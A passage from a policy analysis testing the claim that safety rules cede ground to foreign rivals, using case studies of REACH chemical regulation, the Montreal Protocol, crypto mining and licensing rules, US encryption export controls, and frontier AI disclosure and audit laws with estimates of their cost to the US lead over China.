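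REACH probably made it easier to launch new substances in small quantities. A company can sell almost a ton a year without registering, compared with 10 kilograms before, and it can get a five-year exemption for substances used in product research. Comparing the number of new substances before and after the law does not measure the size of this effect, because the threshold for counting them changed too. But in surveys for the Commission, some companies said they had moved research staff to compliance work.

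### Europe's shrinking share

The fact most favorable to REACH's opponents is that Europe sells a much smaller share of the world's chemicals than it used to.

| Year | EU chemical sales | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | €313 billion | 27% |
| 2012 | €558 billion | 17.8% |
| 2019 | €543 billion | 15% |
| Latest | €635 billion | 13% |

The 1999 and 2019 shares are calculated from sales figures in Statista's *Chemical market share of the European Union (EU-27) worldwide* (2020). The other shares are from CHEManager's *The EU Chemical Industry in a Global Context* (2014) and Cefic's *European Chemical Industry*. European sales grew by 73 percent between 1999 and 2019, before allowing for inflation, but world sales tripled.

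If REACH had driven the decline, the share should have fallen faster as the registration deadlines passed. Instead, it fell by about 3.1 percent a year from 1999 to 2012 and by 2.6 percent a year from 2012 to 2019. The real slowdown was larger, because the 2012 figure includes Britain and the 1999 and 2019 figures do not. REACH may still have done some harm, since Chinese growth also slowed after 2012 and could have hidden the law's effect.

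China now accounts for 46 percent of world chemical sales. Europe's 13 percent is therefore about 24 percent of sales outside China, not far below the 27 percent of the whole world market that it had in 1999. Most of the fall in Europe's share reflects the growth of China's market, which Chinese companies mainly supply. But some of the fall is lost business, because China has also become the EU's largest source of imported chemicals.

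### Why the plants are closing

Roland Berger's *European chemical closures and investments radar 2022-2025* (2025) counted 160 announced chemical closures in Europe, which together would remove at least 37 million tons of annual capacity and about 20,000 direct jobs. New investment fell from 2.7 million tons of capacity in 2022 to 0.3 million in 2025. Marco Mensink, director general of Cefic, said the sector "is under severe stress and breaking" (2026).

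Roland Berger, a consultancy, also recorded the main reason that companies gave for each closure.

| Main reason given | Share of closures | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Energy costs | 49% | European gas cost 3.3 times as much as American gas in early 2026, compared with 1.5 times before the 2022 energy crisis. |
| Low demand | 19% | European plants ran at 74 percent of capacity in spring 2026. Their long-term average is 81 percent. |
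| Overcapacity | 9% | Chinese output grew by 9.1 percent in 2024 and about 8 percent in the first half of 2025. |
| Regulation | 8% | This covers all rules, with no separate figure for REACH. |
| Other | 15% | This includes the cost of raw materials and changes of company strategy. |

The European figures in the last column are from Cefic's *Chemical Trends Report* (2026), and the Chinese ones are from Indian Chemical News' *Disappointing first half of 2025 for EU27 chemical business* (2025).

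Cefic commissioned the count of closures and often complains about regulation, so it had no motive to make regulation look unimportant. The 8 percent share for regulation could still be too low, because Roland Berger recorded only one reason per closure and part of Europe's energy cost comes from regulation, through the price of carbon permits. Roland Berger's *Europe’s chemical industry structural reset* (2026) lists complex regulation, including carbon trading, among the industry's problems. The share for overcapacity is probably too low as well, since the owner of a European plant that loses orders to cheap Chinese imports may blame weak demand.

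As a rough judgment, energy accounts for about half of the closures, and weak demand and Chinese capacity together account for a quarter to two-fifths. Regulation might account for a tenth, or somewhat more if carbon costs are included. REACH's part of that is probably a few percent at most.

The pattern of closures supports a low figure for REACH. If REACH were an important cause, the damage should be worst among specialty chemicals, which cost the most per ton to register because companies sell them in small amounts. But announced closures would remove 4 percent of specialty capacity, compared with 14 percent in petrochemicals, where companies make basic materials in large volumes. Polymers, the long molecules in plastics, don't need registration, although their ingredients do. Yet polymer output fell by 9.2 percent in the year to early 2026, about three times as much as chemical output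 overall. However, the number of closures, unlike the tonnage, was similar across all these groups.

Countries subject to REACH have also fared very differently. In the first quarter of 2026, chemical output was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier in France, 4.3 percent lower in Germany and 9.4 percent lower in the Netherlands. The law can't explain those differences, though it could still be holding all three back.

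Registration also adds far less to a European ammonia producer's cost per ton than the higher price of gas does. Making a ton of ammonia, the basis of most fertilizer, takes roughly 9 megawatt-hours of natural gas. In early 2026 gas cost €42 per megawatt-hour in Europe and €13 in the United States, so a European producer paid about €260 more for the gas to make each ton. Registration costs the producer roughly €1 a ton.

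The German chemical company BASF expected chemical output in 2026 to fall by 1 percent in the United States, even though the country has cheap gas and no registration law as broad as REACH. It expected output to fall by 0.6 percent in the EU and grow by 4 percent in China. Deloitte describes structural overcapacity in the industry, and expects new plants in China and the United States to add more than 8 million tons of capacity for polyethylene, a common plastic, in 2026. These facts are more consistent with a worldwide glut than with harm from a European safety law.

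### The abandoned revision

In October 2020 the Commission announced that it would revise REACH to fix problems such as incomplete registrations and weak control of imports. It postponed the proposal several times, and in September 2025 its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version. On April 27, 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told a European Parliament committee that the revision would not go ahead. She said businesses and citizens needed certainty, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) attributes the decision partly to pressure from member states, notably Germany.

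A requirement to register polymers therefore no longer appears to be under consideration. The Commission can still amend REACH's technical annexes without the Parliament, and might use this power to ask for more data on low-volume chemicals. Lorusso (2026) wrote in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* that by September it was not clear which changes the Commission would choose. One possibility is a safety margin for people's combined exposure to many chemicals.

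Not all worries about competition favored weaker rules. EU leaders had asked in October 2025 for a revision to make the industry more competitive. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, also points to foreign suppliers who ignore the law. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks and found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. The checks were targeted, so the rate for all imports may be lower. The Commission has promised stronger enforcement, which would reduce these suppliers' advantage without weakening any protection.

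### How closely other countries copied it

Several governments have written laws like REACH, but the copies are closest in countries that compete with Europe least.

| Country | How it resembles REACH | Where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Its 2017 law follows REACH almost point by point. | It postponed registration, with deadlines now running from 2026 to 2030. |
| United Kingdom | It kept REACH's text when it left the EU. | It runs a separate register and has repeatedly delayed the deadlines. |
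| South Korea | Its law, in force since 2015, requires registration of existing substances from one ton a year. | Deadlines run to 2030, and the details of testing and risk assessment are its own. |
| China | Companies must register new substances and supply safety data. | Tens of thousands of existing substances are exempt. |

Identical rules can still add to costs. Britain copied the EU's chemical rules, but a company that sells the same chemical in both markets must register it twice and may have to pay again to use the same test data. Common rules save money only if governments also accept each other's registrations.

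China's exemption matters most for competition because it covers the basic chemicals in which Chinese producers have gained most on their rivals. They can supply their home market, nearly half the world's total, without the main burden that REACH imposes. Twenty years after the EU adopted REACH, China, its largest rival, has not adopted that expensive part of the law.

### Ozone and the cost of staying outside

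The treaty that protects the ozone layer directly addressed the problem of some countries restricting an industry while others do not. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but most of Europe did not. American producers then opposed further limits at home, arguing that foreign companies would supply the market instead.

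DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, changed its position in 1986 and came out in favor of an international limit. In March 1988, after a scientific review found that the ozone layer was already thinning, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. The science and the threat of stricter American rules both mattered, but DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it was in a good position to sell substitutes. It had cut back research on them in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal. A limit that also covered its competitors would create a market for substitutes.

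In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later agreed to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and eventually stop importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from them. Countries that had not joined were exempt from these bans if they could show that they met the treaty's limits.

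The two-country model used earlier for deregulation shows why this worked. A country that drops a rule gains ground worth g and does itself harm h. Suppose it also loses t from trade limits if it stays outside while the other country is a member. Staying outside is then better only if g − h is larger than t. With the invented values g = 5 and h = 3, joining is the better choice if the trade loss is above 2.

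If the other country is also outside the treaty, however, no member is there to limit trade, and a country still gains by dropping the rule. Trade limits therefore need enough members from the start, so the negotiators delayed the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Each new member then made it more expensive to stay out.

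Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so the trade limits alone do not explain why they joined. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, also joined in 1992. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

Some cheating continued among members. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Outsiders could detect the violation because distant monitoring stations can measure CFCs in the air, but no comparable method would reveal that a factory had skipped a toxicity test.

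### Answers to the six questions

| Question | REACH | CFC limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | Partly. Importers must register, but many do not, and most finished goods are exempt. | The American spray-can ban did. The treaty bound members and penalized outsiders. |
| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | Small for basic chemicals, but large per ton for low-volume ones. | Large for CFC production, which had to end, but small beside DuPont's total revenue. |
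| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Yes for exports and finished goods, less easily for chemicals sold in Europe. | Under the treaty, a producer that moved outside lost its customers in member countries. |
| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able? | Yes. China has the capacity and low costs. | Yes. European producers already made CFCs, and other countries could start. |
| 5. Will the rival adopt rules too? | Only in part. China exempts existing substances. | Yes. Every country joined, though some had more time. |
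| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes? | No. Energy, demand and Chinese capacity matter far more. | Yes. The treaty ended most CFC production. |

The competitor-based argument against REACH is most plausible for a small European company that makes a few tons of a specialized chemical and exports most of it. Such a company pays the most per ton to comply and competes abroad with companies that may pay nothing. Its losses would hardly show in figures for the whole industry, because it sells so little. A better test would compare European and US exports of the same low-volume chemicals before and after the 2018 deadline.

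## Cryptocurrency rules and encryption export controls

Chemical plants are hard to move, but a cryptocurrency miner can ship its machines abroad in containers, and a programmer can send encryption software overseas in seconds. If safety rules drive business away anywhere, they should do so in these two industries. Both lost business to places with looser rules, but only encryption strongly supports the claim that safety rules cede ground to rivals.

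### China's mining ban

Computers around the world compete to add transactions to Bitcoin's shared record, and the winners earn new bitcoins. This work, called mining, takes specialized machines and a lot of electricity. China had about half of the world's mining power before its government banned mining in June 2021, according to The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*. Officials were worried about financial speculation and miners' electricity use.

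Much of the industry moved within months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second in late June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle miners solve). By late December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban. The American share of computing power rose from 10.6 percent in January 2021 to 35.4 percent in August and 37.8 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18.1 percent by August 2021.

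The ban did not cause all of this shift in bitcoin mining. China's share had already declined steadily from April 2020 to April 2021, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. American mining power grew by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, and machines that left China in June could hardly have been running in Georgia or Texas by the end of the month.

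Not all the miners left China. The country's reported share of the world's mining was zero in July and August 2021 but jumped to 22.3 percent in September, and nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. Many Chinese miners had probably kept working and hidden their location until they felt safer. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets miners' locations from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and a miner can disguise its location by connecting through another country. Germany's reported share in the same data was 3.1 percent, though the center knew of no significant mining there.

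As a rough estimate from these shares, the ban and the earlier decline together removed a little under half of China's mining. If China had half of the world's mining in January 2021, that was about 75 exahashes per second. A year later it had 21.1 percent of a larger total, or about 40 exahashes per second.

Whether China should regret this depends on what the ban was for. Mining employs few people, and the miners who left freed electricity for other uses. Kazakhstan took in many of them, then suffered repeated power outages, raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. But moving a mine does not reduce the world's carbon emissions, and some miners lost access to hydroelectric power when they left China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that the ban made Bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

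### Licenses for cryptocurrency firms

In 2015 New York began requiring a license, known as the BitLicense, from companies that hold or exchange cryptocurrency for its residents. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp estimated that applying cost it about $100,000 in total, including lawyers and staff time. Several companies, including the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex, stopped serving New Yorkers instead of applying.

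The companies that left stopped serving New York customers but did not relocate. Kraken was based in San Francisco and gave up its New York customers without moving an office. Moving would not have helped a New York company, because the license requirement depends on where customers live. Coinbase and Circle obtained licenses, and Gemini, which was based in New York City, operated under a trust charter from the same regulator. New Yorkers had fewer exchanges to choose from, and small firms had the most reason to stay away. But a list of departures doesn't show how many companies or jobs the state would have had without the rule.

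People who think American regulation has driven the industry abroad often cite figures from Electric Capital, an investment firm that counts developers of open-source cryptocurrency software. The American share of these developers fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 19 percent in 2024. The total grew many times over, so the number in the United States rose even though the country's share halved. Much of the growth was in Asia, particularly India, where the number of programmers of all kinds was increasing quickly. Uncertainty about American law may have persuaded some developers to work elsewhere, but the figures cannot show how many.

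The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) is a better test of whether strict rules keep companies away. Its rules for stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value such as one dollar, took effect in June 2024. Rules for exchanges and other services followed in December. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, chose not to seek approval. It objected in particular to a requirement that large issuers keep at least 60 percent of their reserves in bank deposits. Coinbase, Binance and other exchanges then stopped offering trading in Tether's coin in the EU.

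Europe lost access to a popular product, but the company behind it, Tether, was not European. Tether's American rival Circle had obtained a French license in 2024 and could take over some of the business. Coinbase, Kraken and OKX also obtained licenses under MiCA. One license lets a company serve all 27 member states, which made the cost of complying easier to justify. Euro stablecoins remain tiny beside dollar ones, though, so the rule has done little to create European competitors to the dollar.

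The United States passed a stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash or other safe assets for every dollar of stablecoins and publish their reserves monthly. Foreign issuers can sell to Americans only if their home country has comparable regulation. That September, Tether announced a separate coin designed to comply with the law and kept its original one for the rest of the world. The total value of stablecoins rose from about $260 billion when the law passed to more than $300 billion that October. The market was already growing, and the law's main duties may not take effect until January 2027, so this is weak evidence that the law helped, but stronger evidence that it didn't drive the industry away. Much of the industry had lobbied for the law because banks and large companies were reluctant to use stablecoins whose legal status was unclear.

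### What FTX's customers got back

A place that loses a firm to a looser regulator may be better off without it. FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021. It went bankrupt in November 2022, after its founder secretly used billions of dollars of customers' deposits.

FTX also owned a licensed exchange in Japan. Japanese regulators had tightened their rules after thieves stole large sums from two exchanges, Mt. Gox and Coincheck. An exchange had to keep customers' assets separate from its own and hold nearly all customer cryptocurrency offline. FTX Japan stopped withdrawals when its parent failed, but it still had its customers' assets and resumed withdrawals in February 2023.

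| | FTX Japan | Offshore exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals or payments began | February 2023 | February 2025 |
| Wait after the bankruptcy | About 3 months | About 27 months |
| What customers received | Their own cryptocurrency and cash | Cash, based on prices in November 2022 |
| Amount | All of it | About 119 percent of the November 2022 value for claims up to $50,000; 72 percent for larger claims in May 2025, with more to follow |

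The 119 percent was based on the bankruptcy court's valuation of about $16,900 per bitcoin. A customer who had held one bitcoin on the offshore exchange therefore received about $20,000 in February 2025, when a bitcoin cost around $95,000, so the payment could buy back only about a fifth of one. A customer of the Japanese exchange could have withdrawn the whole bitcoin two years earlier.

This protection had drawbacks for Japan. Its exchanges were slow to offer new coins, and Binance gave up its plans there in 2018 after a warning from the regulator. But the exchanges that most want to avoid a rule protecting deposits may include those misusing deposits. Others leave only because complying is expensive. Kraken left New York and stayed solvent, so New Yorkers gained little from losing it. Judging a rule by the number of departures therefore requires knowing what the departing firms were doing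 that the rule would have stopped.

### How the encryption limits worked

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), is therefore about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as hard to guess as a 40-bit key.

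For decades the United States regulated encryption exports as munitions. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). Sellers of stronger products usually needed a license, though the government made exceptions for banks and for foreign offices of American companies. Inside the United States, anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength.

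Export controls on encryption were meant to let American intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress requested, reports that senior intelligence officials expected to lose much of this ability eventually. The controls were meant to delay that loss. They also let the government closely examine new products, since companies had to submit them for review.

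Most of the cost to companies came from having to sell two versions of a product. Writing a weaker version was cheap, but a company then had to market, support and update both, and make sure they worked together. Licensing was also unpredictable. One company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it approval would be a formality.

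About half of the American industry's sales were abroad, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape offered a stronger version of its web browser in American shops, but most Americans downloaded the weaker one for convenience. The National Research Council concluded that the limits had weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

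### The forecast losses

Industry groups gave very different figures for what the limits cost, as the National Research Council recorded.

| Source | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of encryption products exposed in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
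| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of related computer systems exposed in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

The largest figures are for sales that the limits might affect, not for sales that companies expected to lose. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because few customers bought encryption by itself. If a foreign bank rejected a $10 million computer system because its encryption was too weak, the seller could reasonably count the whole $10 million as lost. But the bank might also have disliked the price, and it had no reason to explain its decision to the seller. Other customers never asked American companies for a bid, so nobody could count them.

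The council took the problem seriously even at the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year. It also expected demand to grow suddenly. Switching is expensive once a company has installed software that all its offices depend on, so a foreign supplier that won a customer while the American limits were in force might keep it after the limits ended. The forecasts for 2000 were never fairly tested, because the government relaxed the limits in January of that year.

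### Could foreign buyers get it elsewhere?

An export limit fails if foreign customers can easily buy an equivalent product from someone else. American law therefore required officials to consider whether foreign companies sold something similar when they controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials did not have to do this for munitions, which included most strong encryption.

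Suppose 100 foreign customers want strong encryption. If 90 of them settle for the weak American version and 10 buy from a foreign company, the export limit keeps strong encryption from 90 customers, and American sellers lose the other 10. If foreign products improve and 90 customers buy elsewhere, the limit restricts only the 10 who remain. Better foreign products therefore make the limit less effective and increase the business that American sellers lose.

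In 1996 foreign substitutes for American encryption products were still poor. A survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems had found hundreds of foreign products, but very few were general-purpose programs with encryption built in. When the National Research Council looked at some of the brochures and manuals, it found serious flaws. One British product accepted a one-character key. American products were not necessarily more secure, but their makers had better reputations and distribution, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap. The council judged that the export limits had slowed the spread of encryption, and it recommended relaxing them gradually and keeping some.

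Three years later the substitutes looked better. In a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods, most of them with keys of 112 bits or more. They found that foreign and American products were similar in quality on average. Some foreign companies advertised that buying American meant red tape and weak encryption.

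Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the limits, paid for part of the survey. A count of products is also a poor measure of sales, since a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Individual companies' histories are more informative. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in exported American browsers. It reportedly had half of the European internet banking market by 1998, and at most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption. The limits had therefore helped it win a much larger business than encryption itself. Brokat became insolvent in 2001 after the dot-com crash.

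The Israeli company Check Point led the market for firewalls, which block unwanted network traffic, with a 23 percent share in 1997. But the export limits cannot explain all of its success, because 45 percent of its revenue in early 1999 came from the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

### The government's reply

By 1999 Congress was considering the SAFE Act, which would have removed most of the limits on encryption exports. CCIA (1999), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that the United States was losing its advantage and that this could do "lasting and irreparable harm" to the economy and national security.

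The government's strongest reply was about how people used encryption. The Department of Defense told Congress in July 1999 that strong encryption was "not, in fact, ubiquitously available overseas." A determined buyer could find it, but most people used whatever came with their software, and much of that software was American. Even weak encryption would have been a nuisance to the intelligence agencies if everyone had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording, and it cannot do this if the message is encrypted.

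In March 1999 Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency, testified that ending export controls on encryption would prevent timely intelligence gathering (USIS Washington File, *NSA Official on Encryption Export Control Legislation*, 1999). In 2001 the Department of Commerce still argued that controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption and most new producers were in friendly countries.

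This reply was convincing about ordinary users but less so about the people the agencies most wanted to watch. Major powers already made their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable. A hostile government or a well-funded criminal group had more reason than most customers to look for a foreign product. So the limits probably helped the agencies, but less than one would guess from the number of unencrypted messages.

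### Why the government relaxed them

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. It moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control in 1996 and eased exports of 56-bit products in 1998. In September 1999 it announced that companies would be able to export products with keys of any length to most customers, and the new rules took effect in January 2000.

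Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999), in *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, a report from four senior officials to President Clinton, named better foreign products and the needs of online commerce among the reasons the old policy had become hard to sustain. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and wanted looser rules, add several others:

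- Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, which anyone could copy and modify, so no single company controlled whether encryption went into it.
- A federal appeals court had ruled that publishing encryption code was protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the new rules helped the government avoid a final decision.
- The SAFE Act had passed five House committees.
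- The military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it.

Officials denied that they had given in to industry. At the announcement, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said his department had written the first draft of the new policy (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged that "more terrorists and criminals will use encryption" as a result. The government kept a one-time technical review, reports on where many products went, and the power to block sales to foreign governments and militaries. It also kept its ban on exports to seven countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism.

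The government also tried to get other countries to adopt similar limits, but the effort had failed by the end of 2000. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Each country could decide how strictly to apply this. Europeans then learned more about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, and many suspected that it spied on their companies. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would free most encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States loosened its own rules again so that its companies would not be "disadvantaged," as the Bureau of Export Administration put it in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). In December the Wassenaar members also dropped the 64-bit limit (Koops, *Crypto Law Survey*).

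### Answers to the six questions

| Question | China's mining ban | Licenses for cryptocurrency firms | Encryption export limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the rule bind only one side? | Yes. Miners elsewhere could continue. | Mostly not. Foreign firms need a license to serve local customers. | Yes. Foreign sellers faced looser limits or none. |
| 2. How large is the cost or delay? | Total for miners who obeyed. | Large for a start-up, small for a major exchange. | Moderate: a second version, a weaker product or a long wait for a license. |
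| 3. Can customers or activity move? | Yes, within months. | Firms can leave but lose the customers. Some customers find offshore exchanges. | Yes. Buyers could switch, and code crossed borders easily. |
| 4. Is the rival close enough, and able? | Yes. America and Kazakhstan had room for the machines. | Yes, though some offshore rivals were unsafe. | Only partly in 1996, but much more so by 1999. |
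| 5. Will the rival adopt rules too? | Kazakhstan tightened its rules, but most mining stayed legal. | Often. Japan, the EU and the United States all have rules. | No. Europe removed its limits in 2000. |
| 6. Is the rule large beside other causes? | Yes, though China's share was already falling. | Unclear for firms and developers. | Large for some security products, but probably not for the whole software industry. |

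By 1999, the encryption limits came closest to fitting the argument that a safety rule would cede ground to a rival. They restricted American sellers, good substitutes existed, and the intelligence agencies were losing access anyway. The evidence shows that American sellers lost customers in a few specialized markets, but it doesn't show that the United States lost its lead in software, as the industry had feared. The damage the limits did to Americans' own security was at least as good a reason to relax them.

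New York and the EU could protect their residents even when a company refused to comply, because their cryptocurrency rules applied to any company serving those residents. The encryption export controls restricted only domestic sellers, so they could work only if foreign customers went without strong encryption, and each good foreign product made that less likely. Export controls can last longer when substitutes are hard to make, as they are for advanced AI chips.

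The rules of 2000 were a reasonable compromise. The government stopped trying to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, who could increasingly buy it elsewhere, but it kept the technical reviews, which still told the intelligence agencies how American products worked. If those customers had switched to foreign suppliers, the agencies would have lost that information as well.

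## Disclosure, testing and audit rules for frontier AI

American and European rules for frontier AI mostly require companies to publish how they handle the worst risks and to report what goes wrong. Some also call for testing or audits. None limits the size of the models companies may train. Opponents still argue that such rules could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, and enough figures are available to check that claim roughly.

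### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. Smaller developers of such models only have to publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law is aimed at incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion in damage.

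New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires the same frameworks and reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists the remaining differences. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York and 15 days in California, though both states allow only 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York also makes large developers register every two years and pay for the office that oversees them. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law specifies which tests a developer must run.

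Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, which is much less work than retesting every model. California's legislature had considered annual audits from 2030 but removed them before passing SB 53 (bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53*, 2025).

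The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Developers of any model trained with more than 10²³ operations must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to CSIS, the code calls for outside evaluation unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts.

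The federal government has only a voluntary program, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to be covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners," so the public may wait longer. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

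### Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated the cost of rules like SB 53. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spent $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for similar work at a large company, which pays higher salaries. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

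People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests. They suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. Alexander added perhaps another 1 percent for later rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A 2 percent rise in training costs would reduce a tenfold compute advantage over China to 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

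The training cost is the least reliable of these inputs. Even $25 billion for one model would be almost a third of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Alexander may have been counting the price of an entire data center, which a company can reuse for other models. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) used a much lower forecast of $1 billion by 2027. The group, which supported mandatory testing before release, estimated that testing would cost less than 0.5 percent of the cost of training.

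Alexander's figure of $25 million for testing would be 2.5 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Adding an audit that cost as much as Apollo's whole annual budget would bring the total to 4 percent. A more pessimistic estimate, using the tenfold increase that company employees suggested, would put testing alone at $250 million, or 25 percent. But that would pay about 700 junior researchers at $350,000 each. Rinehart's highest estimate for the RAISE Act's paperwork was 2,810 hours in the first year, which is less than two people's full-time work.

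A 2 percent rise in costs would reduce the compute advantage only slightly. Parrack's 2026 ratio of 9 to 1 would fall to about 8.8, and the ratio between a leading American lab and a Chinese one from 3.5 to about 3.4.

### From cost to days

The formula for converting cost into delay turns these percentages into days. Epoch AI's current figure for growth in compute is fivefold a year, but the table also gives results for slower growth. The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and that 30 percent of the delay spills over to China.

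| Increase in training cost | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at twofold growth | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 days | 2.6 days | 5.2 days | 1.6 days |
| 2% | 4.5 days | 5.2 days | 10 days | 3.1 days |
| 4% | 8.9 days | 10 days | 21 days | 6.2 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 25 days | 50 days | 15 days |
| 25% | 51 days | 59 days | 118 days | 35 days |

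Alexander's 2 percent would shorten a lead of roughly six months by about three days. Even the 25 percent case would leave the United States almost five months ahead. If the lead were only three months and the spillover share were 10 percent, it would shorten the lead by 46 days, or half.

A permanent increase in cost causes this delay only once. A company that pays 1 percent more for every training run stays about two days behind where it would have been, and the gap does not grow each year.

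### Costs outside the testing budget

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. His main objection is that a company cannot keep safety work separate from its other work. Researchers have to coordinate with the people doing the tests, so they try new ideas more slowly. Facebook's legal department, for example, has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5 percent. Compliance work might also put off the ambitious young researchers labs want to hire.

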